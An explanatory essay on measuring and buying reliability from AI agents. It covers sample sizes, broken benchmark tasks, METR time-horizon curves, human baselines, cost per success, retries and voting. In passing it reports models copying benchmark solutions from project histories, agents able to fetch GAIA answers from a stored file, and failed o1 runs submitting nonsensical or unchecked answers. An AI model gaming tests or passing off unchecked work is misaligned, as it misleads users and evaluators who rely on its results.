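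An early version of the study reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but its formula gave a task zero whenever the five runs disagreed, even if only one run differed. Four readers noticed the error. With the formula corrected and newer models added, the scores range from 55% to 87%. The Princeton researchers also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file stored alongside the task or from copies online, and they blocked access to both.

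### The case for three to five nines

In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether users may stop caring how agents fail once failures are rare enough. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for that to happen, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They offer this as a judgement, without a calculation. As the customs example showed, the accuracy required depends on how much an unnoticed failure costs.

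Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring reliability adds information whenever accuracy is below 100%, because it still matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. This answers a related objection, that reliability adds nothing to capability because a model that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely be certain of everything. They accept that consistency isn't always desirable, and suggest dropping the measure when it isn't. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless.

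Slower progress may still be fast, and this is the hardest objection to dismiss. Rabanser and colleagues note that if the trend in their scores continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and that each additional nine is equally hard. That fits common experience in engineering, but their data can't confirm it, because 130 ordinary runs per model on τ-bench and 825 on GAIA are too few to distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%.

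### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results, by the usual 95% standard, is the one for which that chance is 5%. Solving for q gives roughly

q = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show a success rate of at least 99%, a tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure. For 99.9% it takes about 3,000, and for 99.999% about 300,000. One failure along the way raises the requirement by more than half, to about 470 runs for 99%.

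This approximation is too pessimistic for very small samples. METR runs each task six times. For six runs without a failure, 3/n gives an upper limit of 50% on the failure rate, but the exact calculation gives 39%. Six successes in a row are therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

An agent can also meet the required standard and still fail the test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and even one with a rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance. To avoid rejecting good agents, a tester needs either many more runs or an agent far better than the standard.

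The 300 runs must also resemble the work the agent will do. Running one customs declaration 300 times shows how reliably the agent handles that declaration, but very little about how it handles others. For a claim about a whole kind of work, the number of different tasks matters more than the number of repeats. An agent that succeeded in every run of the 26 corrected airline tasks could still be failing on about 11% of airline requests in general.

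Large tests are affordable for short tasks but expensive for long ones. In 2024 Yao and colleagues paid 61 cents for one run of a shop task, including the simulated customer, so 3,000 runs would have cost about $1,830. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, timing one person on each of 3,000 eight-hour tasks would cost $3.6 million, not including the agent's runs. A new model, a reworded instruction or a changed tool can alter the failure rate, so strictly speaking the test has to start again after each change.

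A busy firm could test an AI system's reliability on its own work. An importer with 100 declarations a day would have 3,000 results within a month, but would learn only about the mistakes somebody noticed.

Small samples also make ordinary comparisons less certain. Salman and colleagues ran two agents once on each of the same 100 prompts. One completed 31 and the other 25. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3 points in favour of the lower-scoring agent to 15 points in favour of the higher-scoring one, so the test couldn't establish which was better.

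### Broken tasks

More runs don't help if the test marks correct work as wrong. If 5% of tasks reject every correct answer, a perfect agent scores 95%. Even a tiny share of such tasks is too many when measuring high reliability. If each of 300 tasks had a 1% chance of a faulty answer key, a perfect agent would have only about a 5% chance of completing them all without a recorded failure.

Actual benchmarks have much higher error rates. About 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In this benchmark, agents make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*), but withdrew that recommendation in July.

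OpenAI began with an automated filter, which picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This category is narrower than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

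A good solution can fail because some hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, such as a particular name for a piece of code, or because some instructions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers identified inadequate checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

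The best score had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, although no model could score above about 70% if every broken task rejected every solution. Lenient tests explain part of the difference, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Some models may also have raised their scores by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The 70% ceiling is therefore only approximate, and a score near it could be too low or too high.

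Broken tasks distort the other measures of reliability too. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the original airline tasks with a corrected set, accuracy was higher on the corrected set, and calibration improved most clearly. An agent that solves a task and reports that it did looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Outcome consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a task that rejects every answer produces the same result each time and gets a perfect consistency score.

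### Why METR stops at 80%

METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons but gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% one. An accurate figure would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, because agents reach 99% reliability only on tasks much shorter than their 50% time horizon. Very short tasks are harder to design and harder to get reliable human completion times for. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. A few faulty tasks in a hundred shift a 50% estimate only slightly, but at 99% a single faulty task can account for the only failure allowed in a hundred.

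METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends have been very close. That may be right, but METR can't measure the 99% horizon, so it is extrapolating from the two levels it has measured. Published estimates of the 99% horizon therefore depend heavily on an assumption about how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

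## How much shorter do feasible tasks get as the required reliability rises?

In METR's original data, an AI agent's 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. An agent with even odds of completing a task that takes a person ten hours should therefore complete about four out of five two-hour tasks. At 99% reliability, estimates of the same agent's horizon range from half a minute to nearly nine minutes. They differ so much because they all extend a curve into a range that nobody has measured well.

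### How METR finds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with a set of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Each agent attempts each task about eight times.

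The researchers then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If t is the time the task takes a skilled person and H is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is

p = 1/(1 + e^(b × log₂(t/H)))

The term log₂(t/H) is the number of doublings from H to t, and the slope b sets how much each doubling lowers the odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. With a slope of 0.6, each halving of the task's length raises the odds by 82%. Going from even odds to four to one, which is an 80% success rate, takes about 2.3 halvings, so the task has to be about five times shorter, a factor in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. A 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to one, takes 7.7 halvings, so the task has to be about 200 times shorter.

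Under the formula, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, whether from one minute to two or from five hours to ten.

### Three curves for one ten-hour agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, never changes. (The minutes are those a person would need.) Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

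p = 2^(−t/H)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The longest task an agent can do at a required success rate p is its half-life (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time) multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). For an 80% success rate, that is 32% of the half-life. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is within the margin of error.

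Constant hazard is a strong assumption. An agent that has understood the instructions and found the right files may already be past the most dangerous part of the job. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, the shape κ:

p = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

The hazard stays constant during a task if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ values below 1 for every model tested, with leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ values were no closer to the human value.

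This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was convinced because every model's shape was significantly below 1. The better fit alone didn't sway him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He put the typical shape for AI agents at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models.

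Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of exactly ten hours. The three formulas, with a logistic slope of 0.6 and a Weibull shape of 0.6, give these horizons:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 193 minutes | 121 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 47 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 31 seconds |
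| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The longest estimate of feasible task length is about twice the shortest at 80% reliability and 17 times the shortest at 99%. The gap keeps widening because the curves fall at different rates. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task 10 times shorter under constant hazard, 14 times shorter on the logistic curve and 47 times shorter on the Weibull curve. The Weibull estimate at 99.9% is shorter than any task METR has timed, so it lies outside the range of the data and is better not treated as a prediction.

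The gaps in the table also depend on the fitted parameters. With a shape of 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the Weibull's 99% horizon is 5.4 minutes, longer than the logistic one. With a shape of 0.5, it is under 8 seconds, about 1/24 of the logistic one. With a shape of 0.71, the Weibull matches the logistic curve at 50% and 80%, the two levels METR publishes. But at 99%, the level many users need, it gives 1.5 minutes, half the logistic figure.

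Ord reports a larger gap for the curves fitted to the real data, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The data don't clearly favour either curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's current set has 228.

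The ten-hour figure would also be uncertain. METR (2026) gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for the strongest models, which complete most of its tasks. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, which had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For someone who needs 99% reliability, the choice of curve matters much more than errors of that size.

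### Long tasks as chains of steps

Ord's explanation for a constant hazard is that a long task consists of many small ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is r^n. The number of steps at which it has even odds is

n = ln(0.5)/ln(r)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it gets 99.9% right, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. To complete 69 steps with 99% reliability, it would need to get about 99.985% of steps right.

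Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an optimistic reading of the same formula. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Tests made of short questions may therefore make progress seem to be slowing when the feasible task length is still growing quickly.

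An experiment tested whether real models follow the formula. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the dictionary and the sequence of words are supplied, the model needs no outside knowledge or planning and only has to repeat the same simple step.

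All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered directly, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have a 50% chance, so Qwen3-32B, which started out almost perfect, must have become less accurate as it went on.

A model's accuracy might fall during a long conversation because of the length itself, or because its earlier mistakes lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the conversation's history to contain either no errors or a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was clean, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained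 to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

Earlier mistakes did not make thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, less accurate on later turns. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For other models, hiding the earlier turns helped, but asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

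Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, the accuracies per step would be 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The three models would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of single steps, though GPT-5 could do a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do far better.

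A running total is unusually unforgiving of errors, and the chain formula fits real jobs less well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. Those two actions determined the outcome, so multiplying 98 equal probabilities would describe the run badly. Repeated errors can also add steps, turning a job of 20 operations into one of 80.

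Agents can also recover from errors, which the formula rules out. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a model released a year later. An agent that notices a failed step and tries something else can finish a long task even with a modest success rate per step.

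### Do agents become more dependable as a task goes on?

Hamilton's curves suggest that the hazard falls during a task, but in the running-total experiment some models made errors more often as the task went on. Both could be right, because METR's data compare short tasks with different, longer ones and don't track the hazard within a single task.

That comparison can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Averaged over all the tasks, the agent has a 28% chance of failing in the first hour, but if it survives ten hours, it has a 7% chance of failing in the eleventh. The average falls because almost all the runs that survive that long are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

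METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty, even when they take people the same time. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's results found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if an agent's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that no Weibull or logistic curve of success against task length can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs offer a better test. If the hazard is constant, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a two-hour task of the same kind once. The two-run horizon, the task length at which an agent has even odds of succeeding in both of two runs, should then be half its ordinary 50% horizon. It will be more than half if the hazard rises, because the second hour of a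 long task is then riskier than a fresh start, and less than half if the hazard falls.

The two-run horizon for the leading models was typically about 75% of the ordinary horizon in METR's original data and about 70% in the newer data. This points towards a rising hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord inferred. Zhao's estimates excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in the original data. The newer data are less clear, because Zhao could not exclude a constant hazard for any of the ten leading models when using only tasks that people had been timed on.

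Zhao's conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also assumes that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder in each minute, the same pattern would appear even if the hazard stayed constant during each task. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao had AI tools do much of the mathematics and coding, then checked the results himself. It gives much stronger support for its claim that the usual curves can't show a falling hazard than for a rising hazard. Testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each, would help settle whether the hazard changes during a task.

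How people should use agents depends on whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. If errors accumulate, it should help to break a job into shorter pieces and start each with a clean record. But if failure is most likely early on, every fresh start repeats that risk, and it would be better to let a run that has begun well continue.

Feasible tasks also get shorter when an agent must succeed every time it repeats a task. Zhao cites a preprint in which Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, it would be a little over four hours, compared with two and a half under constant hazard.

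### Shorter tasks are not always easier for AI

All three curves assume that shorter tasks are easier. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the agents' results and comparing it with the time the task takes a human. They adapted a method from school exam statistics that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. Their analysis relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve rather than a straight line, so the slope can flatten or steepen but the curve can never turn down.

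The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent whose 50% horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. The flexible curve was also more accurate than the straight line, on all 12 measures, at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

Most of that improvement came from older agents with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A ten-hour agent's 50% horizon lies well outside the flat stretch, but a user who wants high reliability from it has to shorten tasks across that stretch. The logistic curve in the example predicts that the agent will fail 7% of half-hour tasks and only 0.7% of two-minute tasks. If those tasks are about equally difficult for AI, most of that tenfold drop in failures won't appear. Cutting a half-hour task down to five minutes may then improve reliability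 very little.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this changes what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation explicitly and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Part of the difference depends on whether the horizon is the length at which success drops to 80% for a task of typical difficulty or for a task picked at random. The second horizon is shorter because random tasks include some that are unusually hard for their length. A firm that can't tell hard tasks from easy ones beforehand needs the second figure.

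The time a task takes people sometimes barely predicts whether AI can do it. In a small test on METR's own software, AI models failed in all 30 attempts to write simple comments in ten files, a job that took people who knew the code less than five minutes. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision than for software tasks, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes for visual work.

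### People fail too

A fixed requirement of 99% reliability may be unfair to AI, since people often don't meet it either. Even on the shortest tasks in the data that Kwa and colleagues collected at METR, which take 30 seconds or less, skilled professionals completed only 236 of 249 attempts, or about 95%. On the longer tasks, they completed 286 of 558, or 51%.

People's success seems to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. Ord noted that people had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, with Hamilton's shapes of 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent. On one-hour tasks, the agent would succeed 84% of the time and the person 74%. On 100-hour tasks, the person would succeed 20% of the time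 and the agent 6%.

People may be better at correcting their mistakes, as Ord and Hamilton suggest. But the human curve pools people of different ability, and a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same slow decline even if each worker had a constant hazard. Each agent's curve mixes easy and hard tasks but covers only one agent, so the human and agent curves aren't entirely comparable.

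METR's human failure rate is also a poor estimate of how often an employee fails. METR timed people who were new to each task and encouraged them to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. In the test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An employee who has the right background and can ask a colleague for help should fail less often.

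How a worker fails also matters, so a person and an AI agent that each succeed 50% of the time would not be equally useful. When a person gives up, some time is wasted, but the employer knows the work isn't done. Half of the 32 failed o1 runs that METR examined ended with the agent abandoning the task early and submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer. In the customs example, a broker who hands back a difficult declaration delays the importer, while an agent that files a wrong one costs the importer $20,000.

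The fairest standard for an agent is how often the person it would replace makes unnoticed mistakes on the same work. METR's human data don't provide that rate, because METR timed people to measure how long tasks take, and a failed attempt in its records may mean that the person gave a wrong answer or knowingly gave up.

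## What does one successful result cost, and can retries buy reliability?

An agent that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, to produce one correct result, so each success costs an average of $10. In general, the cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If the success rate is zero, no number of retries will produce a success, whatever the budget.

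Erol, El and colleagues (*Cost-of-Pass*, 2025) used this ratio to compare language models with each other and with people. They estimated what a human expert would charge for each problem, based on typical pay and the time needed, and assumed that the expert is almost always right. The frontier for a problem is the lowest cost per success among the available models and the expert. It never exceeds the expert's fee, because hiring the expert is always an option.

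The study tested ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. On adding two-digit numbers, where nearly every model was right, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents per success and OpenAI's o1 cost 1.9 cents, about 400 times as much. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school pupils, each problem cost an average of $15.33 with Llama and an expert available, but only $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. Those models are long out of date, but it still makes sense to pay for a stronger model only on tasks where a cheap one often fails. The frontier cost of solving difficult maths problems also fell quickly during those months, as the next section describes.

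The frontier is a lower limit on what users would pay because it uses the cheapest option for each problem, and users rarely know in advance which problems a cheap model will get right.

### The cheapest success can be a bad buy

Choosing an agent by cost per success can be a mistake when somebody has to deal with the failures. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compared four agents on 300 programming tasks. The most accurate solved 76.7% of them at 52 cents a task, or 68 cents per success. The cheapest solved 65.7% at 10 cents a task, or 16 cents per success, so it looks more than four times as good by that measure.

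But if a firm needs every task done and has a programmer redo the failures, the accurate agent can be the better choice. Over 100 tasks, it costs about $42 more and leaves 11 fewer failures, so it saves money whenever redoing a failure costs more than $3.80. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, that pays for a minute and a half of a programmer's time.

The extra successes can also be expensive. On the 75 medical tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 38 times for $136 and its Opus 5.5 succeeded 43 times for $354. That is $3.58 per success for Sonnet and $8.23 for Opus, but the five additional successes cost about $44 each. A hospital that would otherwise pay a specialist might consider that cheap. (Five tasks out of 75 is also a small enough difference to be chance.)

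The ratio also leaves out the cost of checking each attempt, which someone must do to know when to stop retrying. If a perfect check costs k per attempt, the cost per success becomes (c + k)/p. For the customs declarations, where an agent's attempt costs $10 and a clerk's check costs $20, that is $60 at a 50% success rate.

### What retries can fix

If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, seven attempts have a 99.2% chance of producing at least one success, since all seven fail only 0.5^7, or 0.8%, of the time. A user who can recognise a correct result stops at the first one, after about two attempts on average. Without that ability, the user has seven results, about half of them wrong, and picking one at random is no more reliable than running the agent once.

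Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are beyond an agent however often it tries. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has even odds on the rest, retries can't raise its success rate above two thirds. METR found roughly this split for its GPT-5 agent.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once, if every task has a 50% chance | Tasks solved at least once, if a third always fail |
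|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 66.4% |

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested retries on SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model of the time, fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success on every fault, the model would have fixed 58% within five attempts. Retries helped a great deal, but they took about 50 times as many attempts as they would have under that assumption.

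Even so, five attempts per fault with the cheap model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The software projects' own tests identified the successful repairs, so nobody had to read all five attempts at each fault.

When a person is available to take over, each failure makes another retry harder to justify. Another attempt is worth its cost only if its chance of success is above the break-even rate, (c + k)/h, which was 15% in the customs example. Suppose the agent's results on declarations split into thirds like METR's. After one failure, the next attempt has a 17% chance of success, so the importer should try again. After two failures, the chance is 10%, so the importer should call the broker. If the automatic check were free and perfect, the break-even rate would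 be 5% and three retries would be worthwhile.

The order of attempts also matters when the budget is small. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gave a small model 1,319 school maths problems and a budget averaging one attempt per problem. The model solved 81.3% of the problems when it moved on after every attempt, but only 33.6% when it retried each problem until it succeeded, because the budget ran out. With three times the budget, the two methods did almost equally well, solving 99.0% and 98.3%.

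Retrying is harder when an attempt changes something in the world. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, running each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks and every time on only 10.9%.

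A hotel couldn't easily achieve that 89.4% in practice. Many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so neither the agent's reply nor its actions reliably showed that it had failed. The researchers also restored the records before every attempt. A hotel can't do that after its agent cancels the wrong guest's room, and a second attempt may add to the damage.

### Tests, people and votes

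The value of retries therefore depends on how the user recognises a success. Automatic tests are the best case, because they cost almost nothing to repeat. For example, a proof checker is a program that can confirm that every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the rules, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. Tests for ordinary software are weaker, because a faulty program may pass all of them.

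*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that tests like these put a ceiling on accuracy that no number of retries can lift. If a test passes every correct result and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted results that are correct is

p/(p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time and the test misses 5% of mistakes, about 95% of accepted results are correct. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, 69% are correct. The agent produces more wrong results on hard tasks, so retrying until one passes is more likely to end with a mistake the test missed. The experiments in that paper covered only programming, but the arithmetic is the same for a clerk checking customs declarations prepared by an agent. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the clerk can miss no more than about 1% of its mistakes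 for an accepted declaration to be 99% likely to be right.

Human checks also cost money on every attempt. Seven attempts at a declaration would cost $70 for the agent and up to $140 for the clerk's time, together more than the broker's whole fee.

Majority voting needs no checker. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is chosen. This removes occasional slips, but if the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of competition maths problems. When they raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which voting or a scoring model picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

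Erol and colleagues found that voting with three or four answers gave no economic gain on any of their six tests. This is because three answers cost three times as much as one, but on a yes-or-no question voting raises the success rate by at most an eighth, from 75% to 84%.

Their measure undervalues voting, though, because it counts a wrong answer only as a wasted attempt. If a declaration depends on a single yes-or-no question, nobody checks it, and a mistake costs $20,000, then raising accuracy from 75% to 84% saves about $1,900 on average for an extra $20. Voting can therefore be a good way to avoid expensive mistakes, even though it is a poor way to get more correct answers for the money.

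### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made voting work far better by applying it to very small pieces of a job. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

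The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with a fresh call for each move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next call. The calls left out any moves before that, so the model had no history of mistakes to continue.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confused reasoning. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer (the worst case), a lead of m votes picks the right one with probability

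1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

A model that gets 99% of moves right has a 50% chance of making 69 moves without a mistake if it is asked once per move. Asking it repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes would cut mistakes to about one per million moves, and it would finish the whole puzzle 34% of the time. A lead of four votes would raise that to 99%, at about four times the cost of asking once per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making very long jobs reliable can cost surprisingly little.

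The actual model made roughly one error per thousand moves when its answers were short, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

This is affordable only when the pieces are small, because votes count only if they match exactly, and two long sequences of moves seldom do. By the researchers' formula, a model with 99% accuracy per move would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

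The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each prompt supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to plan. The moves are all of the same kind, a few numbers describe the position, and a program can immediately check whether two answers agree. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew every correct move. They acknowledge that ordinary software can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to study how well models carry out a known plan.

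Errors were also close to independent, which voting requires. When the researchers ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. There were exceptions even in this task, including one move in the full run that needed 18 rounds of votes. Customs work would probably have many more such exceptions. If the instructions are ambiguous, every call may misread them in the same way, making the vote unanimous but wrong. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important jobs can be divided into steps this simple.

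### How long a task can be before AI costs too much

The cost per success also limits how long a task can be before a person is cheaper. Suppose the hazard rate is constant and the agent's half-life is H hours. Let c now be the AI's cost for each hour the task would take a person, and w the person's hourly wage. An attempt at a task of t hours costs c·t and succeeds with probability 2^(−t/H), so the AI is cheaper when

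c·t × 2^(t/H) < w·t

The t on each side cancels, which leaves

t < H × log₂(w/c)

The same limit applies if the user tries the AI once and gives any failure to a person, because the success rate at the limit is c/w, which is the break-even rate for that arrangement.

With a half-life of two hours and a wage of $100 an hour, the limit is 6.6 hours when the AI costs $10 an hour and 13.3 hours when it costs $1 an hour. Each halving of the AI's cost adds one half-life to the limit, which is two hours in this example.

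If a person also checks the work, which takes 12 minutes and costs $20 for each hour of the task, the AI's cost in the formula rises from c to c + 20.

| AI cost per task-hour | No checking cost | Checking at $20 per task-hour | Same check, half-life of 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 6.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.9 hours |
| $1 | 13.3 hours | 4.5 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Free | No limit | 4.6 hours | 9.3 hours |

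Once checking makes up most of the cost, cheaper models barely raise the limit. A tenfold price cut raises it by one hour, and making the AI free after that adds less than ten minutes. Doubling the half-life still doubles the limit.

Splitting a job can get around the limit if someone can check each piece. If the AI costs $10 and the check costs $20 per hour of task length, an eight-hour task attempted in one go takes 16 attempts on average and costs $3,840 per success, compared with $800 for a person. Split into eight one-hour pieces, each checked and retried separately, it costs $339. That excludes the work of dividing the job and fitting the pieces together, which may be most of the difficulty in a task like debugging, where nobody knows what the next piece is until the previous one is finished.

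### Can price cuts move the limit?

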